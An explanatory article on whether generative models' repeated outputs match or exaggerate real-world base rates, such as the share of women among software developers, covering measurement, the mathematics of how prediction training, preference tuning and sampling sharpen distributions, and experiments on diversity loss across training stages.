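# Whether generative models should match real-world base rates or exaggerate them

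## Matching and exaggerating a base rate

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other material on request, and a request almost never specifies every detail. For example, a request for a short profile of a software developer in the United States leaves the developer's sex open, so the model has to choose one or avoid mentioning it. A detail that the request leaves open is an *unspecified attribute*. A *base rate* is the real share of a group or outcome in a stated population. Women made up 20.3% of US software developers in 2025, according to the annual tables in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*. Suppose someone sends the same request 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation so that no profile can influence the next, and counts the women.

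If the model matches the base rate, about 20 of the 100 profiles describe women. With a true probability of 20%, the standard deviation over 100 draws is 4, so counts from roughly 12 to 28 are within normal chance variation. If the model exaggerates the base rate, the count moves further in the direction the profession already leans, say to 5 women or none. If it evens out the base rate, the count rises towards 50. If it reverses the base rate, women become the majority. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found such a reversal in profiles from Google's Gemini 2.5, in which 85% of the software developers were women.

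A user who sees only one profile cannot tell whether the model matches the base rate or exaggerates it. Some 458,000 American women work as software developers, so a profile of an invented female developer is no more false than one of an invented man. The pattern appears only across repeated outputs, whether one person collects them or a million people receive one each.

A model that produces a man 100 times out of 100 has in effect labelled the occupation rather than described it, or made what van der Linden and colleagues call a "classification-like decision". The label is a good guess about any one developer. Someone who had to bet on the sex of a randomly chosen developer should say "man" every time and would win 80% of the bets, while someone who said "woman" in a random fifth of cases would win only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But the label describes the profession poorly, because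 it leaves out the one developer in five who is a woman. Whether a model should exaggerate the base rate in this way depends largely on whether a request for a profile is more like the bet or more like a request to describe the profession, and this is usually unclear from the wording.

### From probabilities to profiles

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, a sampling procedure draws one, and the process repeats with the longer text. Suppose one token settles the developer's sex, and the model gives "he" a probability of 0.8 and "she" a probability of 0.2. Drawing directly from those probabilities gives, on average, 80 men and 20 women in 100 samples. Most image generators start from random noise instead, and new noise gives a new image, so the men and women in their images can be counted the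 same way.

Usually there is a dial between the probabilities and the draw. The *temperature*, T, changes each probability p according to

p′ = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the options and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the example becomes 0.64 against 0.04, which rescales to about 94 men and 6 women. At T = 2 it becomes 67 men and 33 women. As T approaches zero the likeliest option wins every time, and all 100 profiles describe men. The same model, with the same learned probabilities, can therefore match the base rate or exaggerate it depending on one setting.

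Changing the temperature cannot reverse a majority when there are only two options. It can in generated profiles, where the model chooses among many first names and the name often determines the sex. For example, a model might spread a 0.8 probability of a man evenly over twenty men's names, at 0.04 each, and put the remaining 0.2 on "Sarah". "Sarah" would then be the most likely name, and near zero temperature every developer would be called Sarah. This example is constructed, but it is a reason not to assume that every reversal is a deliberate correction.

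The probabilities come from training. A *base model* has been trained only to predict text. *Post-training* then uses instructions, preferences or rewards to turn it into an assistant. *Preference tuning* is the part of post-training that rewards outputs preferred by human or automated raters. Any of these stages can change the 0.8 and the 0.2, so a skew in the finished product does not by itself show where it arose. Researchers use the term *mode collapse* when outputs concentrate on one or a few answers although many would be acceptable. This can affect traits other than sex. For example, a model could describe a hundred developers who all share a name, a city and a hobby.

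The four patterns above concern a model's *sampled distribution*, the frequencies in its repeated outputs. Asking the model for percentages measures its *stated distribution*, which can be different. A model might well answer that about 20% of US developers are women and then write 100 profiles of men.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers in this field rely mostly on two quantities, entropy and total variation distance. *Entropy*, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when every output is the same and, for two groups, reaches its maximum of 1 bit at an even split. A 20/80 split has an entropy of −(0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8), or 0.72 bits. *Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The table treats the base rate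 as exactly 20%, so five women in 100 outputs give a distance of ½(|0.05 − 0.20| + |0.95 − 0.80|) = 0.15.

| Pattern | Women in 100 profiles | Entropy (bits) | Total variation distance from the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 20 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Exaggerating | 5 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Exaggerating, always a man | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Evening out, fully | 50 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Reversing | 85 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

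Neither entropy nor distance is enough alone. Entropy doesn't show which group is the majority, since 20 women out of 100 and 80 women out of 100 both give 0.72. Distance doesn't show whether a model produces more or fewer women than the real rate, and it ranks the always-male model (0.20) as closer to that rate than the even split (0.30). Many people would still prefer the even split, and they may be right, but they would be judging by something other than closeness to the labour statistics.

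Results for a single occupation also can't distinguish between two kinds of distortion. *Exaggeration* means that outputs are skewed in the same direction as the real figures, but more strongly. A *shift* means that a group is overrepresented in every occupation, or underrepresented in every occupation, relative to the real figures. Five female developers in 100 could result from either. Testing the model on nurses would help, because women hold 87.3% of registered nursing jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics table. A model that exaggerates would produce a higher share of women than that, while a model with a general shift against women would produce a lower one.

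A model that applies one label too often can easily be mistaken for one that exaggerates the label's associations. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) re-examined an earlier experiment in which an image classifier seemed to strengthen the links between sex and objects, such as men and keyboards. The classifier applied the label "man" to 75.6% of images when the true share was 71.2%. When they adjusted its cut-off so that the overall share of men was correct, the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001, which showed that nearly all of it came from a general tendency to overuse the label "man".

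### The world, the training data and people's beliefs

Comparing a model's outputs with the world requires choosing a population, which the request rarely specifies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 20.3% women among software developers, 18.5% among computer programmers, 36.8% among web developers and 57.0% among web and digital interface designers. A request for "someone who builds websites" could reasonably refer to more than one of these groups. The numbers are also estimates. They come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly sample of about 60,000 households that the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the 2025 averages leave out October because a government shutdown stopped the collection. These issues make little difference when a model produces 85 women or none, but they matter when someone wants to know whether 27 is too many.

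Country matters as well, which is why *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) scored image generators against both US labour data and global data. Some findings hold whichever reference figure is used. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that image models drew women in 8–20% of their pictures of cleaners, which is below both the audit's main reference figure for cleaners (46% women) and its figure for janitors alone (29%).

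Outputs can also be compared with the training data. Many papers use "bias amplification" for outputs more skewed than the workforce, but the term has a narrower meaning in the computer vision literature. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) counts a model as amplifying bias only if its rates differ from those in the data it learned from. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) likewise compares the share of stereotypical examples in a dataset, such as male surgeons and female nurses, with the share in the model's output. Suppose that women make up 10% of the developers in a model's training text and 10% of the developers in its output. The model has not amplified bias in the narrow sense, but its share of women is still half the real one. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge that their own measure has this limit, because it treats the correlations in the data as the desired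 truth.

Whether a model appears to exaggerate a base rate can depend on which training images its output is compared with. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared images from Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, with the captioned web images it was trained on. Women appeared in 25% of the training images whose captions mentioned an engineer, but in only 10% of the generated images of engineers. The gap disappeared when the comparison was limited to training images whose captions didn't mention the engineer's sex, 10% of which showed women. Those captions were closer to the test prompts, which never mentioned sex ("a photo of the face of an engineer"). The choice of captions matters because people who write them tend to mention sex when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions gave the person's sex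 for 68% of the images of female mechanics and 30% of the images of male mechanics.

Across 62 occupations, Seshadri and colleagues measured how much further the generated images were from an even split of men and women than the training images were. The average difference was 12.57 percentage points when they used every caption that named the occupation. It fell to 8.66 when they dropped captions that mentioned sex, and to 4.35 when they also kept only captions worded much like the prompts. The model may still exaggerate the imbalance somewhat, but most of the original difference came from comparing the outputs with training images whose captions were unlike the prompts. This helps explain where the skew arose, but it doesn't change how far the generated engineers differ from the real workforce.

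A third yardstick is what people believe about the world. If the public guessed that 12% of developers are women, a model that produced 12 women in 100 would match that belief but exaggerate the real imbalance, while output that matched the base rate might strike readers as trying to make a point. This could matter in preference tuning, because raters may reward output that fits their own picture of a job. Outputs can also influence beliefs. A study of Google's image search by Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) found exaggerated stereotypes in the results for occupations and, according to a summary by van der Linden and colleagues, linked them to perceptions of who works in which field.

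### What models do and what they should do

A *reference distribution* is the set of real-world figures that someone compares a model's outputs with. A *target* is the distribution that someone argues the outputs ought to have. People who want models to match the world treat the reference distribution as the target, but they need an argument for doing so, because the statistics only describe the world.

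Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, scored ten older language models in two ways. They gave the models sentences about people's jobs with the gendered word blanked out, and recorded which words the models favoured. A "descriptive" score measured how often the result fell in the same broad class as the national statistics (mostly women, mostly men, or balanced). A "normative" score measured how often it fell between 45% and 55% for each sex, whatever the real figures were. On US occupations, RoBERTa-base scored 42.81% descriptively and 0.15% normatively. The descriptive score overstates how well the model matches the statistics, because all 42.81 points came from occupations in which women are the majority, as would be expected if the model favoured women for every job.

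The target is often built into the measure, where it is easy to miss. *DebFilter* (2026), which presents a method for correcting image generators, uses a score called Skew, the share of the more common sex in the images for each occupation, averaged over occupations. The ideal score is 50. A model that matched the base rate for developers exactly would score 80 and count as heavily biased, while the model with 85 women in 100 would score 85, hardly any worse. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the target explicit and trains models towards either "Real", the actual statistics, or "Even", equal shares. Before that training, its models' outputs were closer to the real shares than to equal ones but still tended to exaggerate them. Outputs can do both because five female developers in 100, for example, are 15 points away from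 the base rate and 45 away from parity.

This leaves one question about what models do and another about what they should do. The first is whether their repeated outputs match, exaggerate, even out or reverse the real figures, and which parts of training and sampling are responsible. Researchers can answer it by counting and experiment if they state which population they are using. On the second, some people want outputs that match the world, some want a corrected distribution, and some want the model to point out that the request leaves the choice open. Researchers can use a labour survey to measure how far each policy would depart from the present workforce, but not to decide which policy is right.

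## Theory: why training and sampling sharpen distributions

Suppose that 20% of a country's software developers are women, but only 5% of a model's developer profiles describe women. The skew could come from the text the model learned from, from training it to predict that text, from preference tuning, or from the sampler that draws the words. Researchers have developed mathematical accounts of each, which imply very different amounts of exaggeration. Training on prediction should add none, while preference tuning can add an almost unlimited amount, but only if the raters or the reward favor profiles of one gender.

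### What people write about groups

People tend to describe a group by what sets it apart. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, built a model of beliefs on this tendency, starting from an idea of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A trait is *representative* of a group if it is much more common there than in some comparison group. The model measures this with a ratio:

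R(t, G, −G) = Pr(t | G) / Pr(t | −G)

where t is the trait, G the group and −G the comparison group. Traits with a high ratio come to mind first, so people overestimate how common they are. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are over 65, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44, as in the United States as a whole. But the over-65 bracket is where Florida differs most from the country in relative terms, so people think of Floridians as old. They think of the Irish as red-haired for the same reason, although only 10% are. Such stereotypes contain what psychologists call a "kernel of truth": the difference between the groups is real, and people inflate it.

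Suppose 20% of software developers are women, compared with half of a reference group. The ratio is then 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for men and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for women. The model doesn't require a specific rule for turning ratios into beliefs, but a simple one would multiply each share by its ratio and rescale. Before rescaling, this gives 1.28 for men and 0.08 for women, so someone following the rule would believe that about 6% of developers are women instead of 20%.

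The result depends on the comparison group. Women make up 20.3% of US software developers and 18.5% of computer programmers, so comparing developers with programmers gives a ratio of 1.10 for women and 0.98 for men. Women are now the representative type, and the same rule would slightly overstate their share of developers. Bordalo and colleagues tested this dependence in the laboratory by showing people the same group of everyday objects next to different comparison groups. Participants' estimates moved towards whatever the comparison made distinctive. In survey data on American politics, people also exaggerated the real differences between Democrats and Republicans, and more so on issues where the ratio was high.

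The evidence is weaker for sex and race, which most audits of generative models measure. Bordalo and colleagues review many studies that found people's beliefs about sex and race roughly accurate, and others that found people underestimated or exaggerated the differences. Their model is also about beliefs, and does not show that people who hold exaggerated beliefs write exaggerated text. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) applies the ratio to language models' political stereotypes, and warns that some stereotypes have no factual basis.

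Text can mislead a model even if every writer has accurate beliefs, because writers choose when to mention a person's sex. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024) studied that choice for occupations in Wikipedia and Reddit, using US labour statistics for comparison. It acknowledges that the sources don't describe the same people, since English Wikipedia favours famous people.

Seshadri and colleagues examined image captions that gave the sex of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. If 10 of every 100 pictured mechanics are women, the captions mention the sex of about 7 women and 27 men, so women are 20% of the mechanics whose sex is given. The remaining captions cover about 3 women and 63 men, so women are only 5% of that group. A request for "a mechanic" looks like the captions that leave sex out, so a model that has learned the collection perfectly would draw 5%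 women, half their share in the collection.

### Prediction training

Developers train a base model by scoring its predictions with *log loss*. The loss for each token is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in some context "he" follows 80% of the time and "she" 20%. If the model gives "he" a probability of q and "she" the rest, its average loss is

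L(q) = −0.8 log₂ q − 0.2 log₂ (1 − q)

The slope of this curve is zero where 0.8 / q = 0.2 / (1 − q), which gives q = 0.8. The average loss there is 0.72 bits, the entropy of an 80/20 split. A model that evens out the split (q = 0.5) loses 1 bit, and one that exaggerates it loses 0.92 bits at q = 0.95 and 1.34 bits at q = 0.99. A model that gives "she" zero probability has an infinite loss the first time the word appears.

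Log loss is what statisticians call a *proper scoring rule*, because it penalises confidence that the frequencies don't support. It therefore doesn't reward saying "man" every time, which was the best strategy in the bet on a developer's sex. A score that counted only how often a model's top guess was right would rate q = 0.51 and q = 0.99 equally.

The extra loss from getting the frequencies wrong is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the true distribution p and the model's distribution q:

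KL(p‖q) = Σ p log (p / q)

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. At q = 0.95 it is 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20 bits.

So prediction training, done perfectly, reproduces the frequencies of the text in each context without exaggerating them, whether or not those frequencies match the workforce.

Log loss rewards matching the true distribution in the limit, but real training uses limited data and a particular starting point, and both can affect how closely a model matches. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tested this with artificial languages whose true distribution was known exactly. The experiment fitted small GPT-style models to samples from each language, 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes, and compared their diversity with that of the language. Depending on the sample size and starting point, the models were less or more diverse than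 the language. One starting point was already concentrated on the likeliest outputs. The paper describes this as arguably unrealistic for training from scratch, but it could resemble an existing model that developers train further on similar text.

### Preference tuning when raters disagree

Preference tuning has a different goal. In the standard recipe, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and developers fit a reward r(y) to their choices, so that outputs people prefer get higher rewards. The developers then train the model to maximise

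average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where π(y) is the tuned model's probability of producing output y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model from which tuning starts. The examples below treat the reference model as the base model. The coefficient β sets the cost of moving away from it.

The best possible π has a simple form. Setting the derivative for each output to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1, gives

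r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] = constant

with natural logarithms from this point on. Solving for π(y):

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Each output keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, asked what this means when raters disagree. Suppose a share p of raters prefers output y to output y′, and the rest prefer y′. The usual model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, links p to the rewards:

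p = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))]

Developers fit the reward with log loss, so the best-fitting reward reproduces p exactly. Then exp(r(y)) is proportional to p, and exp(r(y′)) is proportional to 1 − p. Substituting this into the optimum gives their result:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

It is easier to use as a ratio of the two outputs:

π(y) / π(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

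In practice β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. Slocum and colleagues take the case where β is 0.1 and 80% of raters prefer y, while 20% prefer y′. If both outputs were equally likely under the base model, the odds after training are 4^10, or about a million to one, and the model produces y 99.9999% of the time. The same result holds for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, because it has the same optimum.

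Here p is the share of raters who prefer a profile of a man to an otherwise identical profile of a woman, not the base rate of male developers. The result therefore doesn't prove that a model will turn 80% male developers into 99.9999%. If raters don't care about gender, p is 0.5, the second bracket equals 1 whatever β is, and the tuned model keeps the base model's proportions, which are 80% men in the table.

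| Raters who prefer the man's profile | Men after tuning, β = 0.1 | Men after tuning, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 73% | 7% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 51% | 86% | 99.5% |
| 55% | 97% | over 99.99% |

With weak regularisation (a small β), even a 51 to 49 preference for one gender nearly eliminates the other from the profiles. No ordinary set of ratings could measure a preference that slight, but a reward model fitted to a finite sample will almost always contain differences of about that size by chance.

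This also qualifies an example from Slocum and colleagues, in which a person has no strong preference between two synonyms but the tuned model uses one of them nearly every time. Under their formula, this happens only if the preference is somewhat uneven, because an exactly even split changes nothing. If the synonyms start out equally likely, a 55/45 split makes the tuned model use the preferred one 88% of the time at β = 0.1, and nearly every time at β = 0.01, as they describe.

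The paper that proposes Soft Preference Learning attributes the loss of variety to the KL penalty, even though a larger penalty means less sharpening. It argues that the penalty's coefficient, β, controls both how strongly training rewards varied outputs and how closely it holds the model to the reference model. Developers who want the model to change a lot must keep β small, which also weakens the reward for variety. Soft Preference Learning sets the two separately.

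Some of the sharpening is useful. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and much of that is probably noise. If 63% of raters pick the better answer and the rest choose wrongly, a model that always gives the better answer is better than one that gives it 63% of the time. But the same formula also applies to a developer's sex, where neither option is a mistake.

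### Raters who like familiar text

Raters who have no view about women in software could still push a model towards men if they like text that reads as familiar. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias*. They point to findings in psychology that people like what they have often seen, and that they judge text which is easy to process to be truer and better. To put this into the mathematics, they use the base model's own probability as a measure of how typical a text is, and write the reward as

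r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the output's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (Their version also has a noise term, which cancels.) Dividing by β and taking the exponential turns the second term into π_ref(y)^(α/β), so the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several outputs are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and the tuned model is the base model with every probability raised to the power γ. This has the same effect as sampling from the base model at a temperature of 1/γ, but training has built the effect into the model.

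With γ = 2, which occurs when α equals β, a base model's 80/20 split becomes 94/6, as it did at a temperature of 0.5. The share of women among nurses would rise from 87.3%, the US figure, to 98%. A 55/45 split would move only to 60/40, and an even split would not change. Typicality bias therefore implies exaggeration in the strict sense, in whichever direction the base model already leans, rather than a shift towards one sex across all occupations.

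Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same request with equal correctness scores, and calculated how probable each response was under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The fitted α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above it raised a response's chance of getting the higher score by 17 to 19 percentage points. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower α values, 0.46 and 0.49.

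This is good evidence that raters favour text to which base models assign high probability. It is less clear that familiarity is the reason, because two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness. A base model may well assign higher probability to the clearer one, in which case part of α measures quality.

Putting 0.57 directly into the formula for γ would also be a mistake, because the HelpSteer test measured typicality as the *average* log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. With β = 0.1, it would give γ = 6.7 and turn 80% men into 99.99%. In a 100-token profile where one word settles the developer's sex and everything else is the same, changing "he" to "she" lowers the log-probability of the whole profile by log 4, or 1.39, but lowers the average by only 0.0139. Multiplying that by 0.57 gives a reward difference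 of 0.008, which corresponds to 50.2% of raters preferring the man. The tuned model would then write 81% men at β = 0.1 and 90% at β = 0.01. These figures are rough as well, since raters might notice the word "she" far more than an average word, or not notice it at all. The size of the effect on an unspecified attribute is an open question that the test was not designed to answer.

### What the optimum allows

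The results on disagreement and typicality are special cases of a more general one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, compared any two outputs at the optimum and found that

log [π(y₁) / π(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

From this they prove that outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model at any strength of regularisation, so lowering β doesn't make a rare output more common relative to an equally good one. They also show that small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. If two outputs start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Dropping the penalty entirely is the extreme case, and it causes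 the "distribution collapse" that *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* had already identified as a flaw of plain reward maximisation.

The formula also gives the reward advantage at which two outputs become equally likely. If a base model writes about men in 80% of its profiles, profiles of women need an advantage of β × log 4, which is 0.139 at β = 0.1. They have that advantage if 53.5% of raters prefer the woman's profile, and any larger share makes women the majority.

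GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction of the KL penalty, which many explanations blame for mode collapse, matters less than the penalty's strength, the differences in reward and the probabilities the model started with. KL divergence is not symmetric, and textbooks call the version used in RLHF "mode seeking" because, when a model is too simple to fit the whole distribution, minimising it covers one peak and ignores the others. They argue that this doesn't apply to language models, which are flexible enough to fit several peaks at once. They also worked out the optimum for the opposite version of the penalty. Its formula is different, but under both versions outputs with equal rewards keep their original ratio.

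### Sampling

Sampling can then sharpen the probabilities produced by training. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds of a man, as typicality bias does with γ = 2, and reduces the entropy of an 80/20 split from 0.72 bits to 0.32. Always picking the most likely token reduces the entropy to zero.

Some samplers cut off unlikely tokens instead of rescaling them. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With the common setting of 0.9, an 80/20 split stays the same because the more likely token alone doesn't reach the threshold, but a 92/8 split becomes 100/0. Top-p sampling can therefore eliminate a small minority even when the temperature is 1.

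The effects of successive stages multiply. Suppose the training text describes 10% of developers as women, so the odds of a man are 9 to 1. Typicality bias with γ = 2 raises them to 81 to 1, and a temperature of 0.5 then raises them to 6,561 to 1. No single step is extreme, but together they turn the real share of 20% into one woman in several thousand profiles.

All of this treats "man" and "woman" as single outputs, but each is a group of outputs, and sharpening the outputs isn't the same as sharpening the groups. In the earlier example of twenty men's names at 0.04 each and "Sarah" at 0.2, a moderate temperature of 0.5 is enough to make women the majority. The men's names add up to 20 × 0.04² = 0.032 and Sarah gets 0.2² = 0.040, so 56% of the developers are women. If the same model wrote "he" or "she" before choosing a name, the temperature would apply to the 80/20 choice first, and 94%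 would be men.

The typicality formula has the same complication because γ applies to whole responses. Slocum and colleagues distinguish between whole-text and token-by-token temperature for a related reason. Rescaling the probabilities of whole texts preserves their ranking, but rescaling token by token can change it.

### Trained models and reversed majorities

Training can end far from its optimum, the result it would reach if it ran perfectly and for long enough. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2. Both answers earned the same reward if the format was right, so the optimum would have kept the base model's ratio between them. But in every run with ordinary training except one, the model collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

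Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. In their idealised version, the pressure on each output is its current probability multiplied by its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose 72% of a model's profiles describe a man, 18% describe a woman and 10% are garbled, and that a proper profile earns a reward of 1 and a garbled one earns 0. The average reward is 0.9, so profiles of men and women both have an advantage of 0.1. But the pressure is 0.072 for men and 0.018 for women, so the ratio of men to women grows even though both earn the same reward.

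Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, which seems too strong for models trained with a KL penalty. The penalty pulls the ratio back towards its original value, and the pressure on the ratio weakens as the garbled profiles disappear. If every output earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and would not move the ratio. Still, developers use weak penalties and stop training after a limited number of steps, so a real model's ratio may drift much further than the optimum suggests.

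The formulas also leave out other parts of post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the collapse to training on instructions and finds it in the token probabilities, before any sampling. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such training can narrow a model's outputs even without preference data. *Sample What You Say* (September 2026) still lists typicality bias and sharpening as "proposed causes".

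None of these accounts explains a reversed majority, such as the 85% of female software developers that van der Linden and colleagues found in Gemini 2.5's profiles. With two options, neither typicality bias nor a low temperature can reverse a majority. An accident like the one with Sarah could reverse a single occupation, but it would favour whichever sex had the less varied names, which need not be women. The preference formula does allow a reversal. If the base model wrote 80% men and β was 0.1, a reward equivalent to 58% of raters preferring the woman's profile would produce 85% women. At β = 0.01, 51% would be enough. But those percentages were calculated backwards from the 85% result, and the formula doesn't explain why raters, or a company's instructions to them, would have favoured women.

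## Experiments on trained models

The formulas for sharpening show what training could do to a distribution. Researchers measure what it actually does by comparing *checkpoints*, copies of one model saved at different stages of training. If two checkpoints differ by a single stage and are tested with the same prompts and sampling settings, that stage caused any difference in their outputs beyond chance. An audit of a finished product can't establish causes this way. But these comparisons are a poor guide to ordinary use, because most published checkpoints are small research models and the test prompts are often survey questions, maths problems or imaginary coin flips.

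### Variety at each stage of training

Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning comes next, and many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model family, through these stages. Olmo 3 has three lines of models that share a base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

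Karouzos and colleagues ran 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, from summarising news to writing stories, and collected 16 outputs for each prompt. They converted each output into a vector representing its meaning and measured the average distance between outputs for the same prompt. The table shows how much each training stage changed that distance, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
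|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | only stage | 93% |

All models ran at a temperature of 0.6, although 1.0 is the recommended setting for the base model. The lower setting makes the base model's outputs less varied too, so the losses might look larger at 1.0.

The Instruct line's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint that had lost 62% of its diversity, and it recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. More post-training therefore doesn't always reduce variety. Karouzos and colleagues point to the sources of the example answers, since two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the 2.3 million examples for Think, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss as base training and should reproduce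 the variety of its examples, however small. But the two lines also differ in their starting points and in the kinds of examples, and nobody tested this explanation by retraining Think on examples from more models.

The results for reinforcement learning fit the theory less well. This stage had no KL penalty, which should allow the most extreme collapse, yet RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's diversity. Two likely reasons are that the reward treats all correct answers alike and that training stopped long before the optimum. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct line. RL-Zero models were also much less reliable, with 50–61% of their first answers on GSM8K correct, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

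Some of the lost variety was mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct outputs only. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of the lost variety had been among acceptable answers. The share remaining was 57–64% for maths and under 10% for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where nearly all the lost variety had been errors.

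This method can't separate good losses of diversity from bad ones in stories, because a story has no correct answer. Think and Instruct stories were about 63% less diverse than the base model's, and an automated judge preferred them more than 97% of the time. But their wording became more varied. In the Think line, a score for the range of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so someone comparing only the phrasing would have concluded that post-training increased diversity.

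Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, varied how strongly training pushes a model in one direction instead of comparing successive training stages. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two answers expressing the two sides of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 separately towards each side of six values, then tested them on held-out questions.

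The models chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the training data. As training continued, they became worse at giving the other side's answer when a prompt explicitly asked for it. Preference tuning had similar effects, which grew stronger as the KL penalty became weaker. These two kinds of narrowing are separate, since a model can describe only male developers by default and still describe a woman on request.

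When the models failed to follow an instruction, they usually also failed to recognise which answer expressed the requested view. Dierking and colleagues took Llama-3.1 checkpoints that had almost entirely lost both abilities and trained them briefly on recognition alone. Both abilities recovered to over 90%, while the default mostly stayed the same. The recognition prompts resembled the instructions, which may explain part of the recovery. The experiment shows that one-sided training can cause both kinds of narrowing, but companies combine many objectives in training, and Dierking and colleagues don't claim that their models are typical of deployed ones.

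### Questions that divide people

Less variety isn't always a worse match to the world. If 98% of people give the same answer to a question, a model that spreads its answers widely misrepresents them. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested how well models predict the distribution of people's answers, using 20 datasets of survey questions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other tasks. Their score is

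S = 100 × [1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, uniform)]

where TVD is total variation distance and "uniform" gives every option the same probability. A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. The fraction breaks down when people split evenly, because its denominator is then zero, so in practice Hu and colleagues divide by the average for the whole dataset.

Researchers compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and grouped the questions by how much people disagreed. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.942, and became a loss once the entropy of people's answers passed about 80% of its maximum, which is a split of about 76 to 24 on a two-option question. The correlation is for averages over groups of questions, and individual questions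 could vary much more.

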